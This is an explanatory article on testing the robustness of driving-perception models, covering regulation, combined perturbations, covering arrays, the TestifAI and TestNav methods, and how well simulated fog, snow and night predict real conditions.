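The EU's AI Act sets no numerical requirement for robustness. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, and their instructions for use must declare their accuracy and how the provider measured it. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers to test these systems before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The article does not define "probabilistic thresholds". The term could naturally be read as a required rate with a confidence bound, fixed before the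 test, but the article does not require a confidence level. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the robustness provisions for high-risk systems.

These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. It cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the burden on companies. The Act applies directly to medical devices, so a heart-rhythm classifier could fall under the 2028 date if the device needs an outside assessment.

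Most of the Act does not apply directly to cars and aircraft. The European Union expects the laws for these sectors to adopt corresponding requirements in due course. For aviation, the 2026 regulation requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account, including the articles on testing and robustness, when it writes rules for AI safety components. This obligation does not add a pass mark.

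A UN forum adopted the first global regulations for automated cars in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, explains that the draft relies on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough, rather than on one performance figure. A meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, describes the drafts as relying less on strict pass/fail criteria than on safety management and monitoring in use. The car maker could include its requirement and the calculation behind it in such a safety case, but the company would itself have to justify the 95%.

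Rules for automatic emergency braking come closer to a statistical test. A UN working party considered a statistical approach to failed test runs while amending UN Regulation 152, which covers these systems in cars and vans. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working party removed the paragraph on this approach and postponed the decision. A later amendment, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2020), addressed the number of test runs and how failures are assessed.

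Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, has also begun to vary its tests. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* describes wider ranges of test settings and the addition of "Robustness Layers", which are meant to reward systems that work in more of the conditions in which crashes happen. Both the UN braking tests and these ratings apply to the whole car, so a supplier cannot take a missed-detection rate for its camera component directly from either.

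## How several perturbations are combined

On a wet November evening, a pedestrian detector has to handle fading light, rain, mist and motion blur in the same image. It can pass a separate test for each condition and still fail when they occur together, because each one reduces the same margin for error.

Suppose a pixel showing the road receives 10,000 photons in clear daylight, and a pixel showing a pedestrian's dark coat 35 m away receives 6,000. Photon noise on the road is √10,000, or 100, so the difference of 4,000 is 40 times the noise. Suppose the detector finds the pedestrian whenever this ratio is at least 4. Mist with 150 m visibility halves the contrast at 35 m. At dusk, the camera receives a fiftieth of the photons, even with a longer exposure.

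| Condition | Difference | Noise | Ratio | Pedestrian found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 4,000 | 100 | 40 | Yes |
| Mist by day | 2,000 | 100 | 20 | Yes |
| Clear dusk | 80 | 14 | 5.7 | Yes |
| Mist at dusk | 40 | 14 | 2.8 | No |

Neither test alone predicts the failure in the last row. If the car is also turning, the longer exposure at dusk blurs the edges of the coat and makes detection even harder.

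### Interaction and independence

To recognise an interaction between perturbations, the tester has to predict what the combined result would be without one. Testers usually assume the perturbations act independently and multiply the separate pass rates. In an example from *TestifAI*, a model is right on 90% of images under one perturbation, 80% under another and 70% under a third. If the effects are independent, it should be right on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% of images under all three.

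This product is correct only for a model that makes no mistakes on clean images, because it counts the clean errors again for every perturbation. One of the models that *TestifAI* tests, a detector of objects on the road, scores 82.2% on clean images. Three perturbations that changed nothing would each score 0.822, and the product would wrongly predict 0.555. The correction is to multiply the shares of clean performance that the perturbations leave intact:

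r₁₂₃ = r₀ · (r₁/r₀) · (r₂/r₀) · (r₃/r₀) = r₁r₂r₃ / r₀²

Here r₀ is the clean pass rate and r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rates under each perturbation alone. With r₀ = 0.95, the prediction in the example rises from 0.504 to 0.558. For the three harmless perturbations it is 0.822, as it should be.

Even the corrected product assumes that images the model gets wrong in fog are no more likely than others to be wrong in rain. This assumption often fails. For example, small, dark pedestrians are hard to detect in both. For a model with perfect clean accuracy, if an image fails the combined test exactly when it fails at least one single-perturbation test, the combined pass rate can be anywhere from 0.4 (no image fails more than one single-perturbation test) to 0.7 (the failures overlap completely). A measured rate of 0.45 is therefore weak evidence of an interaction. Counting the images that pass all the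 single-perturbation tests but fail the combined one is more direct and requires no extra model runs.

The choice of prediction rule also matters when the separate effects are large. Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026) report in *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* that OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions, failed 85% of the time under changed lighting and 96% of the time from a changed viewpoint. They estimated that with both changes present, correcting only the lighting would lower the failure rate by 4 percentage points and correcting only the viewpoint would lower it by 19. In their tests, correcting both lowered it by 85 points. They call this strongly non-additive, which is correct if losses are added. But the product rule multiplies the success rates of 15% and 4% to get less than 1%, so it also predicts almost certain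 failure under both changes. A test report should therefore state which rule it uses.

An engineer who removes one perturbation at a time to find the cause would conclude that neither the lighting nor the viewpoint matters much, so removing perturbations in pairs is also worthwhile. The results also depend on the model, since the effects of combined perturbations mostly added up for π0.5, another robot model in the same study.

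Training a classifier on each perturbation separately does not ensure that it can handle combinations of them. In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers on six separate alterations, including blur, noise, inverted colours and a 90° rotation. The classifiers were nearly as accurate on each alteration alone as on clean images. Their accuracy fell as more alterations were combined, and with five or six they rarely did better than guessing. Much of the drop occurred because the images became unrecognisable, but standard training fell short of clean accuracy on every pair of alterations, even colour inversion with rotation, which destroys no information.

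### When sound and video degrade together

Perturbations can interact especially strongly in a model with two kinds of input, because each input can make up for faults in the other. *AVROBUSTBENCH* (Maharana, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2025) tested models that identify events, such as a laughing baby, from video and sound. Each of its 15 perturbations has five severity levels and alters the picture and the sound at the same time. Rain, for example, adds bluish drops to the frames and a recording of hard rain to the soundtrack.

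They also altered the video and the sound separately for one of the models, CAV-MAE, at the highest severity. The table gives the model's accuracy on two collections of video clips, averaged over the 15 perturbations, alongside the corrected product rule's prediction.

| Clips | Clean | Video altered | Sound altered | Both, predicted | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGSound | 65.5% | 56.0% | 50.5% | 43.2% | 35.5% |
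| Kinetics-Sounds | 88.1% | 75.5% | 81.0% | 69.4% | 58.2% |

The measured accuracy is 8 to 11 points below the prediction. It is also lower than the clean accuracy minus both separate losses, so this counts as an interaction by either rule. The prediction is approximate because it uses averages over different perturbations. The likely explanation is that the model can rely on the sound when only the picture is altered, but not when both are. For the same reason, the earlier calculation for the car's camera and radar used the radar's miss rate among pedestrians the camera had missed.

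Camera and lidar detectors show a similar pattern. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports that every model tested lost more accuracy when both sensors' data were corrupted than when only one was. This comparison alone does not show that the corruptions interact, because two independent losses together would also exceed either one.

Maharana and colleagues pair sounds and images by theme, which is more realistic than combining unrelated faults. But the levels have no common physical unit, so level 5 rain in the picture and level 5 rain in the sound may not represent the same amount of rainfall. Some pairings are also doubtful. For example, heavier snow is louder in the benchmark, but real snowfall makes hardly any noise.

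### The order of application

Applying the same perturbations at the same levels but in a different order can produce a different image. Suppose the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 3 brightness levels and the blur averages nine pixels. Blurring after the noise is added reduces the standard deviation to 1, while blurring first leaves it at 3. In a camera, light passes through the lens before the sensor adds noise, so defocus and motion blur belong before the noise. Denoising happens later, in the image processor, and does average the noise.

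Applying perturbations in the wrong order can cancel most of a test's effect. Fog with 100 m visibility leaves 22% of the contrast at 50 m, so a difference of 40 brightness levels between a coat and the road shrinks to about 9. If the tester then adds sensor noise of 3 levels, the difference is three times the noise. If the tester adds the noise before the fog, the fog formula also shrinks the noise to 22%, or about 0.7 levels. The difference is then still 13 times the noise, as in clear air, so the coat is no harder to separate from the noise even though the image looks foggy.

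It is safest to apply perturbations in the order in which they would occur between the scene and the saved image. For the pedestrian detector, the tester first adds mist and rain to the scene, then drops on the lens, then motion blur. The tester then reduces the light, adds photon and readout noise, and applies the camera's own processing and finally JPEG compression. Noise, clipping and rounding need a fixed place in this sequence, but some other steps can be swapped. For example, blurring an image and halving its light give the same result in either order, as long as the pixel values are proportional to light.

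### Counting configurations

Three perturbations at six levels each, including level 0 (off), give 6³ = 216 configurations. One is the clean image, 15 use a single perturbation, 75 use two and 125 use all three. If the order in which perturbations are applied matters, each pair has two versions and each triple has six, so the total is 1 + 15 + 150 + 750 = 916. Applying them only in their physical order reduces the total to 216 again.

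Testing 216 configurations on 10,000 images still requires 2.16 million model runs. A fourth perturbation raises the number of configurations to 1,296, and six perturbations raise it to 46,656.

A covering array is a list of tests that includes every combination of levels for any two perturbations but is much shorter than the list of all combinations. For example, if fog, rain and dimming each have levels from 0 to 5, the tester can run each of the 36 pairs of fog and rain levels once, setting the dimming level to the remainder when their sum is divided by 6. Fog 4 and rain 5 then go with dimming 3. Any two of these levels determine the third, so every pair of levels for any two of the perturbations appears exactly once. No shorter list can work, because fog and rain alone have 36 pairs.

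The 36 tests leave out 180 configurations, including the most severe one, (5, 5, 5), though they include (5, 5, 4). How much these omissions matter depends on the kind of failure. If the detector fails whenever all three levels are 3 or higher, 27 configurations fail and three of them are in the list, so the tester will notice. If it fails at only one exact combination of levels, the list has a one in six chance of containing that combination.

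The method comes from software testing and is based on evidence about what causes bugs. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two parameters caused most of the software failures studied, and that progressively fewer involved three or more. A two-parameter bug might appear only when the altitude is zero and the volume is below 2.2. NIST advises against testing only pairs, and recommends covering every combination of four to six parameters for strong assurance.

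It is less clear that neural networks fail in this way. A bug is triggered by particular conditions, while a detector can lose some contrast with each perturbation until too little remains. Suppose each of three perturbations halves a contrast of 40 brightness levels, and the detector needs at least 8. Any two perturbations leave 10, so the detector passes every test that combines two, but all three leave 5, and it fails.

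Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems*, state the assumption as a hypothesis. They generated pairwise tests for three steering networks. For each road image, they discarded any alteration that alone changed the predicted steering angle by more than a threshold, then combined the rest. One image gave 121 tests, of which 29 exceeded the threshold for the Autumn network and 95 for Chauffeur.

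These failures are evidence that combined tests find problems that single tests miss, but they can occur without any interaction between the alterations. Two alterations that each shift the angle by 3° would pass a limit of 5° separately and exceed it together if their effects simply add up. Like the filter in *DeepTest*, this one also has the weakness of removing any alteration that the network handles badly on its own.

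*Evaluation of T-Way Testing of DNNs in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, 2021) compared pairwise images with the same number of images made by *DeepTest*'s method. The pairwise images usually activated more of the networks' neurons, but that does not mean they exposed more errors. The paper left the comparison with randomly chosen combinations for later work, so a covering array has not been shown to be better than a random sample of the same size for these networks.

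### TestifAI

A covering array finds failures but does not estimate the pass rate of the configurations it skips. *TestifAI* estimates that rate by predicting the results of tests with three or more perturbations from the results of tests with one or two. For three perturbations at six levels, the method works as follows.

1. The engineer chooses the perturbations and their levels.
2. The program runs the model on the clean images, the 15 configurations with one perturbation and the 75 with two.
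3. It trains a predictor on the results. Each training example consists of a configuration and whether the model was right on one image.
4. The predictor estimates the pass rate for the 125 configurations with three perturbations.
5. The engineer asks for the average over any region, such as "zoom above 2, or brightness 5 with blur 1".

The paper also describes a statistical test that could replace the predictor when perturbations are independent. It compares the measured pass rate r̂ of each two-perturbation configuration with the product r of the separate rates:

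χ² = Σ (r̂ − r)² / [r(1 − r)/N]

N is the number of images. Each term is the squared gap divided by the variance expected from chance. If the product predicts 0.72 and the model scores 0.69 on 1,000 images, the term is 0.0009/0.0002, or about 4.5. Chance alone would give about 1 on average. For 75 configurations, a total above about 96 would be evidence against independence at the usual 5% level.

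With a large test set, the test can reject independence over differences too small to matter. With 10,000 images, for example, a gap of one percentage point gives a term of about 5. The formula also treats the predicted rate as exact and the configurations as separate samples, although both come from the same images. Finally, even if every pair of perturbations is independent, all three together may not be. In the example with the halved contrast, every pair passes and the product predicts that all three together will pass, but they fail.

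The learned predictor is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree splits the training examples by a series of conditions, such as whether blur is above 2, and predicts the average result of the examples that match the new configuration on those conditions. The training examples contain at most two perturbations, so the forest can only average results from such cases. If a third perturbation does further harm, the forest will tend to overestimate performance.

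*TestifAI* checks its predictions by running every configuration for four image tasks and one language task. More than 90% of the 216 predicted pass rates were within 0.1 of the measured ones, but 91 of those configurations were in the training data. If all the larger errors were among the other 125, as many as one in six of the predictions for new configurations could have been off by more than 0.1. For the 27 configurations with all three levels at 3 or higher, the error in the average pass rate was at most 0.109. The paper defines the error as predicted minus measured but calls positive errors pessimistic, when by that definition they are optimistic. This makes it hard to tell whether the predictions tend to underestimate pass rates, which would be the safer error.

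An error of 0.1 is acceptable for finding weak regions but too large to decide whether a detector meets a 95% requirement. Engineers can use the predictions to choose which combinations to test in full.

Skipping the 125 configurations saves 58% of the model runs. *TestifAI* saves more by processing images in batches of 100 and stopping once the pass rate changes by less than 0.005 between batches for several batches in a row. This raised the saving to 83% for traffic signs and about 73% for handwritten digits and road objects, but only to 62% for small photographs, and it added nothing for the language task. The pass rate of a batch of 100 changes in steps of 0.01, so the published rule requires several identical scores in a row. That happens soonest when the model gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong.

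With four perturbations, the clean, single and paired tests make up only 171 of the 1,296 configurations, but the average squared error was comparable to that with three perturbations. Adding some tests with three perturbations reduced the error. Training on low-order tests first worked better than training on the same number of random configurations.

### TestNav

Suppose the engineer wants the worst failures rather than an estimate for every configuration. The most severe setting usually causes the largest loss, but that is not very informative if nothing in the picture is recognisable. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TESTNAV*, therefore search for configurations that reduce accuracy a lot while changing the images little. They score each configuration on two quantities:

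- accuracy loss, which is the clean accuracy minus the accuracy under perturbation, or zero if accuracy rises
- input fidelity, which measures how closely the perturbed images resemble the clean ones

One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. For example, a configuration with a loss of 30 points and a fidelity of 0.9 dominates one with a loss of 25 points and a fidelity of 0.8. It does not dominate one with a loss of 50 points and a fidelity of 0.7, which does more damage. The configurations that no other dominates form the Pareto front, and the search tries to find all of them.

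The search starts with 110 random configurations and runs the model on each. It then creates new configurations by mixing the levels of existing ones and changing some levels at random. After testing these, it keeps the ones that few others dominate, favouring those whose scores differ most from the rest so that it doesn't settle on one kind of failure. The cycle then repeats.

To check the method, Arif and colleagues tested all 1,296 combinations of speckle noise, glass blur, brightness and pixelation on 10,000 small photographs. The classifier labelled 86.7% of the clean photographs correctly. The front contained 27 configurations with either fidelity measure: the structural similarity index (SSIM) or kernel inception distance (KID), which compares two sets of images using features from a trained network. Of the 27, 18 with SSIM and 23 with KID involved more than one perturbation, so testing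 perturbations one at a time would have missed them.

The search saved a modest amount of testing. Across the image, language and programming tasks, it needed to test between 36% and 89% of the configurations to find the whole front, and at 89% it has little advantage over testing them all. It was up to 2.15 times as fast as the other search methods that also found the whole front, but it had the best overall score in only three of eight comparisons, including both image comparisons. Arif and colleagues also tuned the search on the same four benchmarks they used to evaluate it, so the results probably overstate its performance.

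Searching for accuracy loss alone did worse than random search, while searching for fidelity alone came close to the full method and sometimes beat it. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from staying close to the clean images.

The order of the perturbations is questionable too. According to the published formula, the program adds the speckle noise first and pixelates last. Pixelation averages the noise within each block, so these combinations contain less noise than a camera with the same settings would produce.

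### Fidelity to the clean image is not realism

Fidelity measures how closely a picture resembles the clean image, which is different from how realistic it is. Fog with 100 m visibility changes nearly every pixel, so it has low fidelity, yet the car maker's specification includes it. The earlier image with road painted over a distant pedestrian has almost perfect fidelity and is certain to cause a failure, so it would score very well in the search, even though no detector could pass it.

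The choice of measure also affects how many configurations on the front combine three perturbations. Arif and colleagues found four out of 27 with SSIM, compared with 14 when they used KID. The two measures define resemblance differently, so neither set is the correct one.

*TestifAI* measures realism with KID, comparing the perturbed images with the unperturbed ones. Real photographs of a street at night would therefore be rated unrealistic when compared with a set of daytime pictures. It would be more relevant to compare the perturbed images with real photographs of the same condition, where they exist.

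KID can still help flag ruined images if a person sets the limit. For road scenes, inspection suggested that images were generally valid up to a KID of about 0.06. Two configurations with the same total severity fell on either side of this limit, so adding up severity levels cannot replace inspecting the images. One configuration spread the severity over four perturbations and scored 0.044, while the other concentrated it in three and scored 0.088. On a set of small photographs, however, *TestifAI* found recognisable and unrecognisable images with the same KID, so the limit does not carry over between datasets.

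### Combinations that occur on the road

A full grid counts every configuration once, however rarely it occurs. Drawing each condition separately according to its frequency is better, but it still produces combinations at the wrong rates. Suppose the car maker's records cover 1,000 hours of driving, with rain in 100 of them, dusk in 80 and both in 20. Separate draws would give rain at dusk 100/1,000 × 80/1,000, or 0.8% of the time, when the true share is 2%. They would also sometimes combine dense fog with steady rain, even if the records contained no such hour.

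*Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) assigns weights to the elements of each environmental condition and uses these weights to guide the choice of test data. The method assumes that experts can propose largely independent conditions. That assumption is doubtful for light, rain and visibility, so the car maker should sample complete records instead. Each record combines the weather at a certain time and place with what the car was doing there. For example, one record might describe driving in a wet, misty dusk.

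| Recorded value | Settings that follow from it |
|---|---|
| Light of 10 lux | Exposure of 1/50 s instead of 1/1,000 s; a fiftieth of the photons |
| Rain of 8 mm per hour | Streaks 100 pixels long for drops 2 m away; drops on the lens; a wet road |
| Visibility of 150 m | Half the contrast left at 35 m |
| Car turning at 10° per second | Motion blur of about 3.5 pixels |

The settings depend on each other. In daylight, the same turn would blur the image by less than a fifth of a pixel, and the same raindrop would leave a streak 5 pixels long. If the tester chose motion blur independently of the light, many images would show blur that the camera could not produce at that exposure.

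When linking the settings, the tester must also avoid counting an effect twice. Rain clouds darken the street, so a tester who estimates the light from the time of day has to reduce the estimate. A light meter reading taken under the clouds already includes this darkening and must not be reduced again. Similarly, a visibility reading taken in the rain already includes the haze from distant drops, so the tester should add only the streaks from nearby ones. Wet roads are hard to simulate, and it is easier to start from nominal images that the test car recorded on them.

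Some combinations are impossible even when each value is within the operating domain, such as a dry road after an hour of steady rain. Sampling complete records excludes most of these. If the tester changes a record to make it more severe, a short list of rules can exclude the rest.

The share of each condition should reflect how many pedestrians the car meets in it, not just how many hours the car drives in it. If twice as many people per hour cross the road at dusk because of the evening commute, an hour of dusk should count double.

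Random draws then give a fair estimate of overall performance but little information about rare conditions. Suppose 0.5% of encounters with pedestrians happen in wet, misty dusk. A random sample of 2,000 encounters contains about ten of them. Even if the detector finds all ten pedestrians, the 95% lower bound on its detection rate in these conditions is only 74%. The car maker therefore needs a separate sample of about 2,000 pedestrians in these conditions, with its own acceptance threshold. With only an overall threshold, the detector could pass despite failing in these conditions, as with the average weighted by driving time.

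The records may contain no example that combines 100 m visibility, moderate rain and the last light of dusk, which is the edge of the operating domain. The requirement still covers this combination, so the tester should include it. In the photon example, fog at this density leaves 35% of the contrast at 35 m, which reduces the difference between coat and road at dusk from 80 photons to 28. That is only twice the noise, so the detector misses the pedestrian before the tester adds blur.

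The car maker could respond by lowering the speed in these conditions. At 25 km/h on a wet road, the car stops in about 10 m, where 73% of the contrast remains. The difference is then about 4.1 times the noise, just enough for the detector in the example. The permitted speed would depend on light, rain and visibility together, because separate limits for each would miss the case in which the detector fails.

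## Whether simulated conditions predict real ones

The car maker would be setting those speed limits based on simulated fog and dusk, so it needs to know how well the simulation predicts the detector's behaviour in real fog and dusk. A simulation can rank detectors in the right order, predict how much performance each one loses, or reveal the same failures as real conditions, such as missing the same pedestrians. A correct ranking is enough for choosing between two suppliers. Deciding whether a detector meets a 95% requirement depends on the size of the loss, and repairing a detector depends on the individual failures.

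A simulation can succeed at one of these and fail at the others, as in this invented example.

| Detector | Found in clear air | Found in simulated fog | Found in real fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 93% | 80% |
| B | 95% | 90% | 74% |
| C | 92% | 86% | 65% |

The simulation ranks the detectors correctly but predicts that A will lose 4 points, when it actually loses 17. Even if the last two columns agreed, a detector might miss different pedestrians in each condition, such as distant ones in simulated fog and those near oncoming headlights in real fog.

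### Ranking models: the ACDC comparison

Checking a ranking requires reliably annotated images of real bad weather. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) contains 4,006 road images taken in Switzerland, about a quarter each in fog, at night, in rain and in snow. It tests semantic segmentation, in which a model gives every pixel a class such as road, person or sky. The usual score is intersection over union, calculated for each of 19 classes and then averaged.

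The researchers drove every route again in clear daylight and used GPS to pair each adverse image with a clear one. Annotators first labelled what they could identify in the adverse image, then used the clear image and the surrounding video to label much of the rest. Labelling took an average of 3.3 hours per image, or about 13,000 hours for the whole set, which is why engineers would like to do without such data.

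In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested segmentation models trained on Cityscapes, a set of street images recorded in ordinary weather, mostly in German cities. They scored each model on Cityscapes images altered by the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions and on real images from ACDC. They set every corruption to severity 3 because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. They then calculated the correlation between the two scores across models.

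| Synthetic condition | Real condition | Correlation | Variance explained | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All four | 0.759 | 58% | 0.53 to 0.89 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% | 0.40 to 0.85 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% | −0.04 to 0.65 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% | −0.13 to 0.60 |

The last two columns follow from the correlations. The ranges assume that the 26 Cityscapes combinations the study lists are independent models. Many of them share components and differ mainly in size, so the true uncertainty is larger.

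Synthetic frost predicted the ranking in real fog better than synthetic fog did, although the two ranges overlap and testing other models might reverse this result. The frost corruption lays a semi-transparent picture of frost over the image, and Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that models may find this similar to fog. The synthetic fog does not depend on distance. The weak result for night is unsurprising because ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes images brighter, and even a darkened photograph lacks the noise and street lamps of a real night. None of the 15 corruptions imitates rain, so the study could not compare synthetic and real rain.

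### What a correlation across models shows

A correlation of 1 means that the real scores lie on a rising straight line when plotted against the simulated ones. The line can have any positive slope and any intercept, so the correlation does not measure the size of the loss. In the invented table above, the correlation is over 0.99.

A high correlation can also arise without realistic weather. If some models are better than others on every kind of image, their scores will rise and fall together on almost any two test sets. A partial correlation removes this effect:

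r_sr·c = (r_sr − r_sc·r_rc) / √[(1 − r_sc²)(1 − r_rc²)]

Here s is the score in simulated weather, r the score in real weather and c the score on clean images. If s and r correlate at 0.76, and each correlates with c at 0.85, the partial correlation between s and r controlling for c is only 0.14. Agnihotri and colleagues report no such correction, so the models' general quality may account for part of their 0.759 correlation. But general quality can't fully explain performance in bad weather. In ACDC, the network HRNet, which had scored 80.4% on Cityscapes, scored only 35.3% on the adverse images, below the 38.0% of the older DeepLabv2.

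### Can engineers stop collecting real data?

Agnihotri and colleagues infer from the average correlation that "we do not need to go into the wild" to photograph bad weather, though they are more cautious in their closing discussion, where they name fog and brightness as gaps. The strong claim doesn't follow from their results. Nobody could have known that synthetic snow would predict well and synthetic fog badly without comparing the synthetic images with ACDC's photographs. A car maker that needs a fog test also can't rely on an average that the snow result raises.

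The evidence also covers only one task, one severity level and models trained on one dataset. *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, from the same research group, repeats the claim that synthetic corruptions can stand in for real ones, but tests object detectors only on synthetic corruptions. Applying the claim to a pedestrian detector is therefore still an extrapolation from segmentation.

Retraining can also change the ranking. Sakaridis and colleagues trained four networks separately on Cityscapes and ACDC. In adverse weather, HRNet ranked last of the four when trained on Cityscapes and first, with 75.0%, when trained on ACDC. A buyer whose supplier will retrain the detector on real fog should therefore rank the candidates after retraining.

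### Two older objections

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions and corrected for clean accuracy. Their measure, effective robustness, is

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

where acc₁ is the accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ the accuracy on the changed one, and β(acc₁) the accuracy on the changed test that ordinary models with the same standard accuracy reach.

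By this measure, robustness to synthetic changes predicted robustness to natural ones weakly at best. This contradicts Agnihotri and colleagues less than it appears to, because the natural changes in the older study were newly collected photographs, objects in varied scenes, and neighbouring video frames, not fog or snow. The older study also removed the effect of clean accuracy, which the newer one did not.

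The other objection is that models can be tuned to a benchmark even when developers keep the test corruptions out of the training data, as they usually do. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed that the alterations used in training can still resemble those corruptions. Overlaying slightly shifted copies of a photograph, for example, produces something close to motion blur. They trained a small network with 512 different sets of alterations and measured how close the nearest training alteration came to each test corruption. Error tended to rise with this distance, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of 15 corruptions. They then built new corruptions that differed from ImageNet-C's. Training methods designed for robustness did markedly worse on these than on ImageNet-C, although some still beat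 ordinary training.

A supplier can produce the same effect by training on fog from the program the car maker uses for its acceptance test. The car maker should therefore reserve for testing at least one fog simulator, and preferably some real recordings, that the supplier has never seen.

### When the choice of simulation decides the winner

*Failure or Drift?* (Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper, 2026), a more recent paper by members of Agnihotri's group, supports the case for caution. It tested programs that work out a camera's path from its images, comparing two learned programs, DPVO and DROID-SLAM, on one recorded drive altered in 115 ways. DPVO was more accurate in 30 of 43 comparisons under simple image alterations such as changed contrast, but DROID-SLAM was more accurate in all 33 comparisons under effects that use depth or other scene structure, including fog, rain and low light.

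They then compared combined alterations with real drives. The table gives DROID-SLAM's advantage in metres of position error; a negative value favours DPVO.

| Simulated condition | Real condition | Simulated advantage | Real advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain with changed contrast | Rain | 18.0 | 16.4 |
| Fog with changed contrast | Winter morning | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| Brightness with changed contrast | Cloudy evening | 5.5 | −10.9 |

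The program that did better in the simulation also did better in the real drives in two of three conditions. This is weak evidence of agreement, because a coin toss would get at least two of three right half the time. The real drives also followed different routes from the simulated one, and even on clear drives the better program changed with the route. The study gives stronger evidence that the ranking reversed between the two kinds of simulation, because both used the same route. An engineer who had run only the alterations that need little computation would have chosen DPVO. Thomas and colleagues recommend using those alterations for broad screening, depth-based ones for particular mechanisms, and real recordings as the final check.

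### The size of the loss

In *S2R-Bench*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared performance losses under real and simulated conditions. They recorded real snow, fog and glare around Beijing with a camera, a lidar and two radars, and altered clear recordings with existing simulation programs. The table shows average precision, in percent, for a camera-based car detector trained on clear recordings.

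| Condition | Real | Three simulators | Closest simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light snow | 25.2 | 21.8 to 31.4 | 23.1 |
| Moderate snow | 9.1 | 15.4 to 22.4 | 15.4 |
| Fog | 7.9 | 22.7 to 30.6 | 22.7 |
| Strong light | 22.4 | 15.5 to 31.5 | 16.5 |

In light snow, the detector's score under the closest simulation is about 9% below its score in real conditions, while in fog it is 187% above. With a fourth simulation program, the detector scores 38.8 in every condition, probably because the program alters only the lidar data, so 38.8 appears to be the detector's score on unaltered images. If so, real fog lowered the score by 31 points and the most severe simulated fog lowered it by only 16.

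Wang and colleagues count a simulation as good if its score is within 30% of the real one, which is far too loose for an acceptance test. If a detector finds 90% of pedestrians in real fog, a simulation that predicted 63% would qualify. Choosing the closest of three programs after seeing the real result also makes the simulators look better than they are, because one of three widely spread scores has a fair chance of being close to the real one.

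The simulation was too severe for lidar, although it was too mild for the camera. A lidar detector scored 37.6 in real fog but 24.4 in simulated fog. Differences between the scenes may explain part of this gap. The same detector scored 54 and 58 in real snow but never reached 35 on any altered version of the clear recordings. Snow does not make cars easier for a lidar to detect, so the snowy scenes were probably easier to begin with. Scene differences could also have skewed the camera comparison in either direction.

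The gap between simulated and real scores also depends on the detector. After Wang and colleagues trained the camera detector on real recordings of adverse conditions, it scored 21.5 in real fog and 20.0 in the closest simulation, a difference of about 7%. The fog programs had not changed, so a car maker can't validate a simulator once and trust it for every later version of the detector.

### The same failures

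There is far less evidence on whether simulated and real weather cause the same mistakes. Snow shows why a good ranking does not settle this question. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained a separate model for each condition, road and pavement scored lowest in snow, probably because snow makes them look alike. ImageNet-C's synthetic snow had the highest correlation with real snow in the study, but it draws flakes over the picture without covering the ground, so it is unlikely to produce this confusion.

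Developers of simulators more often check whether the images look realistic. Li and colleagues set two real ACDC photographs beside their rendered weather to illustrate how fog hides distant objects and how wheels leave dark tracks in snow. *CrowdCC* (2026), a crowd-counting benchmark, compares its synthetic rain and snow with real images on two measured properties each, and requires every severity level to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real values. The paper states that this comparison does not test whether model rankings carry over to real weather.

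Generative models can now produce convincing pictures of bad weather. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) used a jury of vision-language models to judge whether pictures showed the intended weather. The jury accepted 93.3% of real rain photographs and 93.3% of rain pictures generated by the image editor Qwen. For snow, it accepted 91.7% of the real photographs and 92.5% of the generated pictures. But the edited pictures still differed from real bad-weather photographs when measured by embedding distance, partly because they began as clear-day scenes. A picture can pass the jury even if a pedestrian's outline is sharper than it would be in real rain, and that difference can affect a detector's output.

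Physics-based simulations need the same check. Panwar and colleagues simulate fog with a stated visibility in metres, but they advise validating any result on real measurements before applying it to real fog.

### Testing in physical weather

Matched recordings such as ACDC's come closest to a controlled comparison outdoors, but traffic changes between the two drives as well as the weather. Sakaridis and colleagues also mounted the camera outside the windscreen in clear weather and at night, and behind it in fog, rain and snow, so the glass is part of the difference. Mohamed and Huang point out that fewer people and vehicles are on the streets in fog, so foggy recordings contain fewer objects to detect.

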